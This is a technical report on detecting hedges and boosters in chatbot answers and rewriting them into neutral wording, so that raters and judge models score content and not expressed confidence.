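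Bakhshi compared 225 argumentative texts: 75 by human experts, 75 by other human writers, and 75 by four models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models used 0.114 performed markers per sentence, about twice the rate of the experts (0.057) and the other writers (0.058). The models still used genuine markers about twice as often as performed ones, at 0.242 per sentence.

These counts are provisional. A language model did the labelling, and Bakhshi did not formally check its reliability against human coders. The prompts also told the models to acknowledge a counterargument and to "engage honestly with uncertainty". Bakhshi thinks the instruction about uncertainty probably reduced performed hesitancy, but the instruction could just as well have increased it, so the ratio for ordinary chatbot answers could be higher or lower.

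Deleting performed markers and keeping genuine ones is not a reliable rule. Bakhshi's genuine class includes "certainly" and "clearly", ordinary boosters that a neutralizer can usually delete. In "From a certain perspective, free will and determinism are compatible", the opening phrase is a performed marker that adds almost no information, but deleting it leaves the stronger claim that the two are compatible, which many philosophers deny.

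Stock phrases about complexity contain no plainer claim to keep. The only way to remove the hesitancy from "The relationship is deeply nuanced and admits no easy answers" is to delete the sentence. Deleting it would also help the model's rating, since a rater might reasonably mark the answer down for padding. Bakhshi's distinction is more useful for judging an answer than for editing it.

### Hard cases

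A rewriter should keep "about" in a phrase like "about 30", because it can't know how strictly a rater will read a bare number. If a bus has 31 passengers, "about 30" is true and "exactly 30" is false. People often take a bare round number loosely, so they might accept "30 passengers", but they read a bare year such as 1932 as exact. Approximators need not express doubt. A mathematician can be entirely sure that approximately half of the prime numbers have the form 4N + 1, to use one of Lakoff's examples.

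When the truth test is hard to apply, it helps to ask whether a fully informed speaker would still need the expression. If so, it is part of the claim. On a medicine leaflet, "may cause drowsiness" means that some patients become drowsy, so a person who knew everything about the drug would still write "may". But a person who knew what caused a crash would drop the word from "A power cut may have caused the crash".

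The phrase **"there is a 70% chance"** can usually be removed without changing the claim when the fact is already settled. In "There is a 70% chance that the capital of Australia is Canberra", the number can only describe how sure the speaker is, just as "I'm 70% sure" would. A rewriter should keep the number if the outcome is still open, as in a rain forecast, where the number is the answer and a rater can compare it with other forecasts. The number should also stay if it reports a measured frequency or if the user asked for a probability.

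Removing the first phrase from "According to the 2019 trial, the drug halves the risk of stroke" changes the claim. If a larger trial later finds no benefit, the full sentence is still true, but "The drug halves the risk of stroke" is not. In Prince and colleagues' scheme, the phrase is a shield, so removing it should leave the claim unchanged. The truth test is the better guide here because a rater who wants to check the sentence needs to know which trial to look up.

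Deleting "if measured by span" from a claim that a bridge is the longest makes the claim broader and possibly false, because a bridge can have the longest single span without being the longest from end to end. Moving the condition can also change the claim. In an answer that gives both a date and a ranking, the condition applies only to the ranking, but a rewriter that moves it to the front of the sentence may attach it to both.

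**"I think"** can usually be removed, unless the user asked for the model's opinion. When removing "I don't think", the rewriter has to keep the negation. "I don't think the bridge opened in 1932" becomes "The bridge did not open in 1932", because deleting only the phrase would leave the opposite of what the speaker meant.

**"I don't know"** on its own makes no claim about the bridge, and the rater should see that the model gave no answer. In "I don't know, maybe 1932", it hedges a guess, and "maybe" already shows that the year is only a possibility. "Nobody knows who designed the bridge" is a claim about the historical record, and it could be wrong.

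"Visitors must have a ticket" states a rule, and deleting "must" turns it into a description of the visitors. "The bridge must have opened by 1932" draws a conclusion from evidence. Whether "must" is part of the claim there is disputed, as it is for "might".

### Do "might" and "must" belong to the claim?

Szarvas and colleagues cite two accounts of words like "might". On the first, "The bridge might be closed" suggests that the bridge is closed and shows that the speaker has little certainty or evidence for it. On the second, the sentence describes a possible state of the world, so its claim is that closure is compatible with what people know. Deleting "might" leaves the claim unchanged only on the first account.

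Conditional sentences give a good reason to treat "might" as part of the claim. "If the bridge might be unsafe, close it" is an instruction to act on a possibility. Without "might", the instruction applies only if the bridge is unsafe. The speaker asserts nothing about the bridge in either if-clause, so "might" can't be expressing the speaker's doubt and must be part of the condition.

The argument that "might" expresses the speaker's attitude comes from how people reply. If one person says the bridge might be closed, another can answer, "No, I've just driven across it." That reply is about the bridge. If the first person had claimed only that closure was compatible with what they knew, the reply would miss the point, because that claim was true when they made it. Those who think "might" is part of the claim can answer that the claim covers what everyone in the conversation knows, so the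 second person's news makes it false. Their opponents have to explain what "might" means in the if-clause, and neither argument is decisive.

A neutralizer doesn't need to decide which account is right to handle "might" inside an if-clause, because it should keep the word under either one. In a simple statement, it has to weigh two possible mistakes. Deleting "might" can attribute to the model an error it didn't make. If the bridge turns out to be open, "The bridge is closed" was wrong, but "The bridge might be closed" was not plainly wrong. Keeping "might" leaves some evidence of how sure the model sounded.

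A reasonable compromise is to replace hedges of similar strength with a single word, such as "may" for "might", "perhaps" and "could conceivably". Equally noncommittal answers will then look more alike. This doesn't remove the penalty on hedged answers, because a judge model that marks down "might" will probably mark down "may" as well.

"Must" is safer to remove. It sounds like a booster but signals an inference. Someone standing in the rain says "It's raining", while someone who sees wet umbrellas says "It must be raining". Both speakers claim that it is raining, which is why "It must be raining, but perhaps it isn't" sounds contradictory. Deleting "must" hides the speaker's inference but adds no new claim about the weather.

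"Probably" is closer to "I think". Both give one answer, though a speaker can add "but perhaps it didn't" to either without contradiction. If the bridge opened in 1931, a rater would mark both "It probably opened in 1932" and "I think it opened in 1932" wrong. Treating the two alike is therefore fair when the fact is settled, although removing either one makes the answer sound surer.

### What to delete, replace and keep

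The table turns these decisions into rules, with invented sentences about the bridge.

| Class | Example | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shield in the first person | I think it opened in 1932. | Delete | It opened in 1932. |
| Booster that adds only emphasis | It is definitely the longest. | Delete | It is the longest. |
| Probability of a settled fact | It probably opened in 1932. | Delete | It opened in 1932. |
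| "Must" for an inference | A 1932 photograph shows traffic, so it must have opened by then. | Delete | A 1932 photograph shows traffic, so it had opened by then. |
| Negated shield | I don't think it opened in 1932. | Replace | It did not open in 1932. |
| Possibility word in a simple statement | It could conceivably have opened in 1932. | Replace | It may have opened in 1932. |
| Approximator or degree word | It opened in about 1932. It is very long. | Keep | Unchanged |
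| Possibility or chance as the finding | High winds may close the bridge. | Keep | Unchanged |
| Permission or obligation | Lorries must use the other bridge. | Keep | Unchanged |
| Source or another person's belief | According to the city archive, it opened in 1932. | Keep | Unchanged |
| Condition or specific caveat | It is the longest if measured by span. | Keep | Unchanged |
| Performed hesitancy | From a certain perspective, it is the longest. | Keep | Unchanged |
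| Statement that the answer is unknown | I don't know when it opened. | Keep | Unchanged |

For the original bridge answer, these rules give the edit shown earlier. The rewriter removes the first-person shield "I'm fairly confident" and the emphatic booster "definitely" but keeps the approximator "about". It also keeps the "may" in "this may depend on how length is measured" because "may" is the standard possibility word. If the model had written "could conceivably depend", the rewriter would change only those words, to "may depend".

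That caveat is close to one of Bakhshi's examples of performed hesitancy, "It depends on how one defines causation". The caveat refers to measurement without specifying which way of measuring would change the ranking. "The longest if measured by span" would give the rater something to check. A rewriter should not add that condition, because the model left it out and the rater should be free to mark the answer down for that.

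Deleting "definitely" also removes a slight inconsistency in the original answer between calling the bridge definitely the longest and conceding that this may depend on the measure. Raters may therefore score the model slightly higher for an improvement the rewriter made.

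## How accurately can software find hedges and boosters?

The best detectors find roughly nine out of ten hedges in text like their training examples, but some become almost useless on other kinds of text. Researchers know much less about how well software finds boosters, because the main collections of labelled text leave them out or mix them with hedges. A rewriter can only follow the rules for deleting, replacing and keeping words if a detector finds the right ones first. Developers can detect hedges and boosters with a word list, a tagger trained on labelled sentences, a model that scores how certain a whole sentence sounds, or a language model prompted to find every marker.

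### Precision, recall and the cost of each error

Precision is the share of flagged expressions that are markers. Recall is the share of markers that the detector flags. Suppose a set of answers contains 100 markers and a detector has precision and recall of 0.8. It flags 80 markers and leaves 20 in place. Those 80 are 80% of everything it flags, so it also flags 20 harmless phrases, which the rewriter may then edit.

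Researchers usually combine precision (P) and recall (R) into an F1 score, 2PR/(P + R). F1 is 0.8 in this example, or 80 on the 100-point scale that many papers use. It is closer to the lower of the two numbers, so a detector with perfect precision and a recall of 0.5 scores 0.67, which is below their average of 0.75.

A neutralizer that relies on a detector with an F1 of 80 can miss at least one marker in most answers. If precision and recall are both 80%, each answer contains four markers, and the detector misses them independently, it catches all four in only 41% of answers (0.8⁴). It also flags almost one harmless phrase per answer on average.

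F1 gives false alarms and misses equal weight, but for hedges a false alarm usually does more harm. If the rewriter deletes "may" from "High winds may close the bridge", the rater scores a claim the model didn't make. A missed hedge usually leaves the answer with the penalty it already had. But if the rater is comparing two equally hedged answers and the detector misses the hedge in only one, that answer is at an unfair disadvantage.

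Missing a booster is probably worse than deleting a word mistaken for one, at least with human raters. Deleting "clearly" from "The date is clearly printed on the plaque" loses a detail but adds no claim, whereas a missed "definitely" may discourage the rater from checking a wrong answer. Most of the judge models tested so far react only slightly to boosters, so a miss matters less with them. Deleting a negated booster can change the meaning: without "definitely", "It is not definitely the longest" becomes a denial instead of a doubt. A developer should therefore favour precision for hedges and recall for boosters, and leave negated boosters unchanged.

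### Word lists with rules

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* uses a four-step program with its short word list to measure how sure models sound when they explain moral verdicts.

1. It converts the text to lower case and splits it into words.
2. It looks for each entry as a whole word, so "may" doesn't match the start of "maybe". The entries "seem" and "appear" also match longer words that begin with them, such as "seems".
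3. It ignores a match if one of the three words before it is a negation, such as "not" or "never".
4. It subtracts the number of hedges from the number of boosters and reports the difference per 100 words.

A neutralizer would skip the last step and pass the matching words to the rewriter. In the bridge answer from the first section, the program would find "definitely" and "may" but miss "I'm fairly confident", so it would find one of the two expressions that should be removed. It would also miss "about", but the rewriter should keep that word anyway.

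The table applies the same rules to invented sentences.

| Sentence | What the program does | Why this is a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Visitors may cross on foot. | Flags "may" | The word gives permission. |
| The bridge opened in May 1932. | Flags "May" | The program ignores capital letters. |
| The new paint improved its appearance. | Flags "appearance" | The word only begins like "appear". |
| The date is clearly printed on the plaque. | Flags "clearly" | The word describes the printing. |
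| I do not think the bridge is definitely the longest. | Flags "definitely" | "Not" is five words back, outside the window. |
| There is no doubt it definitely opened in 1932. | Ignores "definitely" | "No" is inside the window, but the sentence is emphatic. |
| It is unlikely to have opened in 1932. | Finds nothing | "Unlikely" is not on the list. |

Some of these mistakes matter little for comparing averages over thousands of explanations, because they affect every group in much the same way. But a neutralizer edits individual sentences, so each mistake can damage an answer.

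The right word list also depends on the subject. The researchers left "reasonable", "understandable" and "valid" off their hedge list after checking 200 uses of these words in the models' explanations. None was a hedge, and about two-thirds were plain judgments such as "Your reaction is reasonable". They warn that such choices may not suit other subjects and that the list only partly captures longer hedges such as "I'm not entirely sure, but".

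More elaborate rules can do better. Ningrum and colleagues' UnScientify system searches scientific sentences for 89 patterns of words and grammar, then checks whether the rest of the sentence cancels the doubt, as in "no evidence to support this hypothesis". On 975 sentences, it correctly decided whether the sentence expressed uncertainty 80.8% of the time. It found 96% of the uncertain sentences, but 29% of the sentences it flagged were not uncertain. A neutralizer needs to flag fewer sentences wrongly, even if it misses more hedges. The researchers had found 880 of the 975 sentences by searching for known cue words, which probably favours a pattern-based system.

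### Trained taggers

A trained tagger learns from sentences in which people have marked the words that express uncertainty, called cues. It can use the surrounding words to distinguish "may" for permission from "may" for doubt. *The CoNLL-2010 Shared Task* (Farkas, Vincze and colleagues, 2010) describes a competition that tested such taggers on the same sentences. Linguists marked cues in biomedical papers and Wikipedia paragraphs, and competitors wrote programs to detect which sentences contained any. In the test set, 790 of the 5,003 biomedical sentences and 2,234 of the 9,634 Wikipedia sentences were uncertain.

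*You Should Probably Read This* (Katerenchuk and Levitan, 2024) reports that the best program in the competition reached an F1 of 60.2 on Wikipedia. Adel and Schütze (2016) later raised the score to 67.5 in *Exploring Different Dimensions of Attention for Uncertainty Detection*. They used an attention model, a neural network that learns how much weight to give each word, and had it compare each word with known cue phrases. Katerenchuk and Levitan reached 69.7 by adding information about parts of speech. A simpler model of theirs scored 70.2, but they found it by trying all their models on the test sentences, so part of that gain may be luck. For comparison, a program that flagged every Wikipedia sentence would score 37.6.

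Scores on biomedical text are much higher, with a best F1 of 86.2 in the same review. Biomedical authors hedge with a fairly stable set of words, such as "suggest" and "may". The Wikipedia annotators were looking for "weasel words", which give an opinion without a source. These include "some people", "many" and "best", which are acceptable in other sentences, so a program has to judge whether the text supports the claim. The Wikipedia cues also include "clearly" and "obviously", so a tagger trained on these labels might find some boosters, but it would put them in the same class as "perhaps".

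These scores are for whole sentences, but a rewriter needs to find the exact words. Britto and Khandelwal (2020), in *Resolving the Scope of Speculation and Negation using Transformer-Based Architectures*, trained three language models to label each word as a cue, part of a longer cue or neither. They used BioScope, the biomedical collection used in the competition, and a collection of product reviews. The table gives F1 scores for BERT, one of the three models.

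| Training text | Tested on biomedical abstracts | Tested on product reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Biomedical abstracts | 93.1 | 27.9 |
| Product reviews | 61.4 | 92.7 |
| Both | 92.4 | 90.2 |

The other two models also did badly when trained on abstracts and tested on reviews. RoBERTa scored 35.1, slightly better than BERT, and XLNet scored only 10.8. Reviewers use different words to express doubt, and the annotators of the two collections may also have defined cues differently. Training on both kinds of text solved most of the problem for BERT, but XLNet still reached only 64.3 on reviews. Bakhshi (2026) still calls hedge detection highly domain-dependent. A tagger for chatbot answers will therefore probably need to be trained on labelled chatbot answers.

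### Finding what a hedge applies to

Once a tagger has found a cue, a second model can identify its scope, the part of the sentence the cue applies to. In an example from Farkas and colleagues, "Mild bladder wall thickening raises the question of cystitis", the cue is "raises the question of" and its scope runs from "raises" to the end of the sentence. The thickening is outside the scope, so it is stated as fact, and only the diagnosis is uncertain.

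Grammar determines the scope of a hedge or booster in most cases. The scope of a verb such as "may" usually runs from the verb to the end of its clause, while an adverb such as "perhaps" can cover the whole sentence. In "The bridge opened in 1932 and may be the longest of its type", "may" casts doubt only on the ranking. A rewriter can often delete a word without knowing its scope, but it needs the scope when it moves words. Otherwise it might produce "The bridge may have opened in 1932 and be the longest of its type", which also casts doubt on the date.

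The competition counted a scope as correct only if a program found the exact cue and both ends of the scope, so wrongly including a citation at the end counted as an error. Under such strict scoring, the earlier systems in Britto and Khandelwal's review reached F1 scores of about 55 to 70. Their own models scored up to 97.9 on abstracts and about 90 on reviews, but they counted each word separately, which is more lenient. Each model also received the position of the cue, so a system that has to find the cue first would make more errors.

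Scope models generalize better to new kinds of text than cue taggers do. Scope models trained on abstracts still scored between 75 and 84 on reviews. This may be because sentence grammar varies less between kinds of text than the words used to express doubt do.

The same method could replace the three-word negation window. In *NegBERT*, Khandelwal and Sawant (2019) trained BERT to mark the words that a negation affects, however far away they are. The model scored 91 to 96 per word on biomedical text, product reviews and Sherlock Holmes stories. Punctuation often marks the ends of a scope in the biomedical and review collections, which makes the task easier. The model still scored 92.4 on the stories, which lack this shortcut.

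### Scoring a whole sentence

Detectors that search for cue words can miss sentences that express doubt without one. *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications* (Pei and Jurgens, 2021) gives the example "Further research is necessary to understand whether this is a causal relationship". Trained annotators read sentences about scientific findings from news stories and paper abstracts, and rated on a six-point scale how certain each finding sounded. Pei and Jurgens then trained SciBERT, a language model for scientific text, to predict the average rating.

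The model's predictions correlated with the human ratings at 0.63 on the full test set and at 0.57 on a random sample of findings, where they accounted for about a third of the variation in the ratings. The number of hedges in a sentence also correlated moderately with its rating (0.55 across the labelled data). But a simple model based on how often each hedge word appeared had no predictive value on the test sentences.

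Pei and Jurgens also asked what each finding was uncertain about. Doubt about whether something was true or would happen lowered the overall certainty rating sharply, while doubt about a number, as in "approximately 250 individuals", lowered it only slightly. If raters of chatbot answers react the same way, leaving in approximators such as "about" makes an answer sound only slightly less certain.

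In *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024) trained models to score assertiveness in a wider range of writing. They had people rate 800 texts from five sources, including newspaper comments, Reddit arguments and explanations written by Llama 3 8B. Their fine-tuned version of GPT-4o had less than half the squared error of Pei and Jurgens' model.

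They also trained models on four of the sources and tested them on the fifth. An 11-billion-parameter Llama model, which they added in 2025, had an error between 0.82 and 0.92 whichever source they left out. Pei and Jurgens' original model had an error of 0.83 on its own scientific findings but 2.31 on the Reddit arguments. Training on varied text therefore seems to help scorers as well as taggers.

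To compare the GPT-4o scorer with ordinary readers, Ghafouri and colleagues had 467 people in the United States rate explanations by GPT models. Each explanation had an original, a less assertive and a more assertive version. The paper reports the overall correlation between the scorer and the readers as 0.59 in one place and 0.55 in another. The correlation fell to 0.40 among the original versions, 0.37 among the more assertive ones and 0.05 among the less assertive ones. The scorer could distinguish cautious texts from assertive ones but could hardly rank cautious texts by how cautious they sounded.

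A scorer also doesn't show which words to edit, so it can't replace a tagger, but it could identify sentences for the tagger to check again. If a sentence scores low but has no flagged words, the tagger may have missed a hedge, or the sentence may express a doubt that should stay, as in the example about further research.

### Asking a language model to list the markers

A developer can also prompt a language model to do the tagging. The prompt defines hedges and boosters, gives the rules for what to delete, replace and keep, and asks for an exact quotation of each marker with its type. A simple program then checks that every quotation appears in the answer, which catches any wording the model has invented. This method needs no training data, and the prompt can explain distinctions that a word list can't capture, such as "may" for permission versus "may" for doubt.

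The best published result comes from *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, in which Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite extracted hedges with a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 1.0 on 300 samples that the researchers had labelled by hand. At those rates, it would find all the hedges in a text containing 100 of them and wrongly flag about three other phrases.

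But the task was easier than a neutralizer's. The researchers had told the answering models to be brief and to use at most one marker per sentence, and they discarded any sentence with more than one, which would have excluded the bridge answer. They also looked only for hedges, so the result doesn't show how accurately software can find boosters.

Ningrum and colleagues got a much weaker result from GPT-4. They gave it no examples and asked whether each of their 975 scientific sentences contained scientific uncertainty. Its best accuracy was 73.8%, compared with 79.9% for a fine-tuned RoBERTa model and 80.8% for their own rules. They counted any lack of knowledge or precision as uncertainty, even in sentences without a hedge, so GPT-4 had a harder task than Gemini. GPT-4 is also an old model, and current ones may do better.

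GPT-4 was also inconsistent. The researchers asked it each question three times, and with the most accurate prompt and settings, its label changed for 98 of the 975 sentences. Across all prompts and settings, the number ranged from 35 to 113. Fewer labels changed when they lowered the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is.

Newer models' verdicts still vary a little. *Jagged Judges* (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.6 Opus, on 14 judging tasks, some of which involved judging how much an answer to a political question hedged. Repeating the question, adding a random string to the prompt or swapping the order of two arguments changed between 2% and 9% of verdicts on average, depending on the model. The researchers chose cases likely to make the judges uncertain, so the rate on ordinary answers is probably lower.

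The models changed their verdicts much more often under pressure. When the researchers told them that three independent reviewers disagreed, they reversed 54% of their yes-or-no verdicts on hedging. A detector that runs once per answer doesn't face this pressure. But a developer who wants a second model to check the detector's list of markers should have that model make its own list, since the detector may drop correct markers if another model disputes them.

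### How little labelled data there is for chatbot answers

The large collections of labelled text come from biomedical papers, Wikipedia, news and product reviews, but much less labelled text exists for chatbot answers. The 300 samples used to test Gemini cover only hedges, in short answers with at most one marker per sentence. Ghafouri and colleagues' 800 texts include 160 explanations by Llama 3 8B, but people rated each text as a whole and did not mark the words that made it sound sure or unsure.

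None of the collections above provides a usable test of booster detection. BioScope marks only speculation and negation, and the Wikipedia labels put "clearly" in the same class as "perhaps". A developer could therefore report a high F1 for "epistemic markers" even if the detector misses most boosters.

There is even less evidence for other languages. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* is a partial exception. Three people per language labelled GPT-4o answers that contained epistemic markers. The researchers then trained a separate Llama-3.1-8B classifier to imitate each person and used the majority vote of the three classifiers as the label. These classifiers sort whole answers into three classes and don't mark words. Agreement between the people was also only fair to moderate, so no detector could match all of them.

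Translating an English word list would not fill this gap, because some languages express doubt through grammar. In French, "le pont serait fermé" means the bridge is reportedly closed, and the verb form alone shows the writer doesn't vouch for the claim.

A developer can measure a detector's recall on a fairly small sample of the chatbot's answers. If people mark 100 hedges and the detector finds 80 of them, its true recall probably lies between 71% and 87%. With 400 hedges and the same success rate, the range narrows to 76% to 84%. The developer needs a separate sample for boosters, since a detector that finds most hedges may still miss boosters.

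## How is an answer rewritten in neutral wording?

A rewriter can delete the words that a detector has marked, replace them from a table, pass the sentence to a model trained on earlier edits, or prompt a language model to reword the whole answer. The two methods that use a model produce smoother sentences, but they also change more words that have nothing to do with confidence. With any method, the developer must decide what counts as neutral. Plain statements are the obvious choice, although readers take them as confident.

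### Deleting the marked words

Deletion means removing a span and repairing the grammar around it. Deleting an adverb such as "probably" usually leaves a complete sentence. When a rewriter deletes "I'm fairly confident", the "that" after it must go too, and deleting "I think" from "The bridge, I think, opened in 1932" also means deleting both commas. Some entries in the word list from *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* are harder to delete. Deleting "seems" from "The bridge seems to have opened in 1932" removes the main verb, so the rewriter must also change "to have opened" to "opened". In "It is unclear when the bridge opened", "unclear" is the main statement, so a rewriter can't delete it.

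Editing one sentence can also break its link to the next. Suppose an answer reads "I'd guess it opened in 1932. Treat that guess with caution." Deleting "I'd guess" leaves the second sentence referring to a guess that is no longer there, and the rater can still see that the model was unsure.

Under the earlier rules for what to delete, replace and keep, deletion removes only "I'm fairly confident" and "definitely" from the bridge answer. A program that simply deleted every match on the short word list would produce something worse:

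> I'm fairly confident the bridge opened in about 1932, and it is the longest of its type, though this depends on how length is measured.

The clearest sign of the model's confidence stays in, and the caveat becomes a definite claim.

### Replacing words from a table

A substitution table pairs each marker with a standard replacement, such as "may" for "could conceivably". It gives the same result every time, and a developer can read the whole table before using it. It also handles phrases that the rewriter can't simply delete, such as "I don't think".

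The entries have to match grammar as well as wording. Replacing "I'm fairly confident" with "I think" works at the start of the bridge answer:

> I think the bridge opened in about 1932, and it is the longest of its type, though this may depend on how length is measured.

The same entry turns "I'm fairly confident in that date" into "I think in that date". A developer can add an entry for each construction, but the table grows quickly and still treats "may" the same way whether it expresses permission or doubt.

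### Training an editor

A rewriting model learns from pairs of sentences, one from before an edit and one from after it. In *Automatically Neutralizing Subjective Bias in Text*, Pryzant, Diehl Martinez and colleagues (2019) collected 181,496 pairs from Wikipedia revisions made between 2004 and 2019. Wikipedia's editors often revise sentences to meet the site's neutral point of view policy. The experiments used only pairs in which the editor had changed or deleted a single word, with 53,803 for training and 1,000 for testing.

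Their first system, MODULAR, joins a detector to an editor. The detector gives each word i a probability pᵢ that it is biased. The editor is a neural network that turns each word into a list of numbers, hᵢ, and then writes a new sentence from those lists. The join between the two is a single addition:

hᵢ′ = hᵢ + pᵢ · v

Here v is another list of numbers, learned in training and the same for every word. A word with a probability near 0 enters the editor almost unchanged, while a word with a probability near 1 has most of v added to it. The editor is trained to rewrite words that have v added and copy the others. A user can also set the probabilities by hand to choose which words the system edits. The second system, CONCURRENT, takes in the biased sentence and generates the neutral one in a single step, without separately marking which words are likely to be biased.

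Crowdworkers compared each edited sentence with its original without knowing which was which. They rated the difference in bias from −2 to 2, where a negative number means the edit reduced bias. They also rated the difference in meaning from 0 (identical) to 4 (totally different).

| Method | Same edit as the Wikipedia editor | Difference in bias | Difference in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the word the detector picks | 38.2% | −0.32 | 1.11 |
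| Replace it with a predicted word | 36.6% | −0.33 | 1.14 |
| MODULAR | 45.8% | −0.47 | 1.00 |
| CONCURRENT | 44.9% | −0.42 | 0.76 |
| Wikipedia editor | 100% | −0.55 | 1.13 |

Both trained systems reduced bias more than simple deletion did, without changing the meaning more. Replacing words one at a time was no better than deleting them. The first column understates how well the systems did, because a sentence often has several good edits. Of the 50 errors Pryzant and colleagues examined, 42% were edits that differed from the Wikipedia editor's, and four-fifths of those still made the sentence neutral. The systems tended to delete a word even where a replacement would have been better. The meaning ratings are less reliable than the others, since the crowdworkers agreed only moderately about bias and even less about meaning.

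These models would be a poor choice for neutralizing chatbot answers, because Wikipedia uses "neutral" in a different sense. In a sample of 500 pairs that the researchers labelled by hand, 58% corrected loaded wording, such as by changing "pilfered from" to "based on". Only 25% concerned how believable a claim sounds, and many of these edits add doubt. One editor changed books "revealing" a conspiracy to books "alleging" one, and another changed "proves" to "may prove". Such edits suit Wikipedia, where articles should not present disputed claims as fact, but in an answer awaiting a rating they would add the hedges that a neutralizer is supposed to remove.

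An editing model trained on these pairs might delete "definitely" from the bridge answer but also change "the longest" to "one of the longest", since a Wikipedia editor made the same change to "the deepest game in the world". The rater would then score a weaker claim than the one in the original answer.

The EMBER benchmark inserts hedges and boosters into plain answers. A developer could make better training pairs by reversing this method, with the marked version as the input and the plain one as the target. The training set would also need sentences that the editor should leave alone, such as those that contain "about" or name a source. Otherwise the editor would learn to delete every qualification.

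### Prompting a model to reword the answer

Prompting needs no training pairs, but the model may edit far more than instructed. In *Seeing Like an AI*, Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 neutralize 200 passages from the same Wikipedia collection. GPT-4 removed 79% of the words that the Wikipedia editors had removed, but those words made up only 37% of its removals. Excluding common words such as "the", it added or removed 13.9 words per passage, compared with 3.8 for the editors. It also added more words than it removed, while the editors mostly cut.

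Telling GPT-4 to change only what was necessary helped somewhat. With the simpler of two prompts, the share of its removals that the editors had also made rose from 37% to 47%, but the share of the editors' removals that it also made fell from 77% to 67%. Newer models probably follow such an instruction better.

Readers may not object to the extra changes. In about 70% of comparisons, crowdworkers judged GPT-4's version more neutral than the Wikipedia editor's, and they usually found it more fluent too. Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that the grammatical and stylistic changes influenced these judgments. Such polishing is a fault in a neutralizer because it can improve a badly written answer more than a well-written one, which hides a difference that the rater should see.

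Two attempts to neutralize the same passage can change its certainty in opposite directions. One passage said that a herbal medicine clinic "can treat" certain conditions. The Wikipedia editor changed this to "treats", which sounds more certain, while one of GPT-4's versions used "claims to treat", which sounds less certain.

A more detailed prompt can specify what has to stay fixed. Macharla Vasu and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 a set of "content integrity rules" when it made confident and cautious versions of research papers. The main ones were:

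- Keep every fact, claim, result, number and citation.
- State everything that the original states, and introduce nothing new.
- Copy technical terms and names word for word.
- Keep roughly the same length.
- Return only the rewritten text.

The prompt for the confident version also let the model make claims sound surer by using fewer hedges "where the original meaning permits", but told it not to change a claim's strength or scope. The model rewrote one section at a time without seeing the rest of the paper, so it could not bring in content from other sections. Of the sentences in the confident versions that the researchers could match to an original, 80% were unchanged.

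The rules did not prevent every change of meaning. The researchers also ran the prompts on passages from their own paper. In one, a rewrite that "should preserve" the scientific content became one that "preserves" it in the confident version, which turned a requirement into a statement of fact. In another, papers that "also differ" in quality became papers that "invariably differ". Unlike the prompt used here, a prompt for neutral wording would not call for extra boosters, but it would still rely on the model to treat "should" as a requirement.

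The length rule also suits a neutralizer badly. Deleting markers shortens an answer, and a model that has to keep the length might add other words in their place. A better rule is to add only words that the grammar requires.

Without such rules, a prompted model might turn the bridge answer into something like this invented version:

> Opened around 1932, the bridge is considered the longest of its type, although rankings vary with the method of measurement.

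The prompted version reads well, but "is considered" attributes the ranking to unnamed people, and "rankings vary" is more definite than "this may depend". With good rules, prompting should produce the same version as careful deletion.

The most extensive rewriting makes two answers identical except where they disagree. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), a study of language bias in judge models, first has a model answer the question in its own words without seeing the two candidate answers. A second prompt then rewrites both candidates in that style and requires them to match outside a tagged slot. Two answers about the bridge would become "The bridge opened in 1932" and "The bridge opened in 1937". The wording can't favour either answer, but the method only works when the whole difference fits in a slot. If only one answer discussed the bridge's length, that part would have to be cut for the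 two texts to match.

### Why edits to marked spans are easier to check

A rewrite is easier to check if the rewriter may change only the marked phrases. In a 300-word answer with four marked phrases, a program can confirm that the rest of the text is identical, and a person has to read only the four replacements. If the whole answer is rewritten, the person has to compare the two versions sentence by sentence, because a condition could have been dropped anywhere. Software can list the differences, but when the rewriter has merged or reordered sentences, most of them will be harmless and a damaging one is easy to miss.

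Span edits are also reversible. If neutralizing an answer changes its rating, a developer can restore one phrase at a time and rate the answer again to find which edit caused the change.

A language model can list the phrases to change along with their replacements. *UnBias-Plus* (Radwan, ElKady and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for biased language whose models list each biased phrase with a reason, a severity score and a suggested replacement. The software then finds where each phrase starts and ends. The models also write a complete neutral version, but building the rater's text from the listed replacements is better for a developer who wants to check the result, because the complete version may contain changes that are not on the list.

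On 350 samples of news text, the smaller of the tool's two models found 85% of the biased words and the larger found 71%, but the larger was better at leaving unbiased text alone. The larger model would be the better choice for hedges, because wrongly deleting a hedge usually does more harm than missing one.

Checking only the spans does not ensure that the edits are correct. For example, deleting "may" from a caveat changes only one word but still alters the claim. This check also cannot fix the missing-guess problem, where an edit in one sentence requires a change in the next, unless the rewriter marks both places.

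### A plain statement is not neutral

Deleting a hedge leaves a bare assertion, which people treat almost like a boosted one. A rough estimate from the reliance experiment by Zhou and colleagues is that deleting "definitely" would lower reliance by about 10 points, while deleting "I'm fairly confident" would raise it by about 14 and deleting an average hedge would raise it by about 76. An answer that began with "I'm not sure" would then sound far more certain than the model's original wording. This change is a certainty distortion because the rewrite was meant to preserve meaning but altered how sure the answer sounds.

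Plain wording can also be the style a rater likes best. Zhou and colleagues scored common answer openings with a public reward model from the OpenAssistant project. Plain openings averaged 4.03, openings with boosters 0.82 and openings with hedges −1.86. Under the formula from the first section, a gap of 5.9 points gives the plain opening a more than 99% chance of being preferred to the hedged one. The reward model is old and the openings contained no answer, so the gap may be smaller for complete answers. The bias was much weaker in the human preference data behind that reward model, where annotators chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones.

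Any wording conveys some degree of confidence, including an answer's original wording. Macharla Vasu and colleagues warn against treating the original papers as a style-neutral baseline, because authors differ in how much they hedge. A developer can only choose which degree of confidence every answer will convey.

### Three possible targets

**Stating every claim as a bare assertion** requires the fewest edits. In Zhou and colleagues' 2023 study, only 5% of the answers that models gave without special prompting contained a marker, so most claims would need no change. The distortion is small on average but falls almost entirely on answers in which the model expressed doubt. A short note could explain to raters that a program has standardized the wording and that a plain statement does not mean the model was sure, but some raters will probably still read it as confident.

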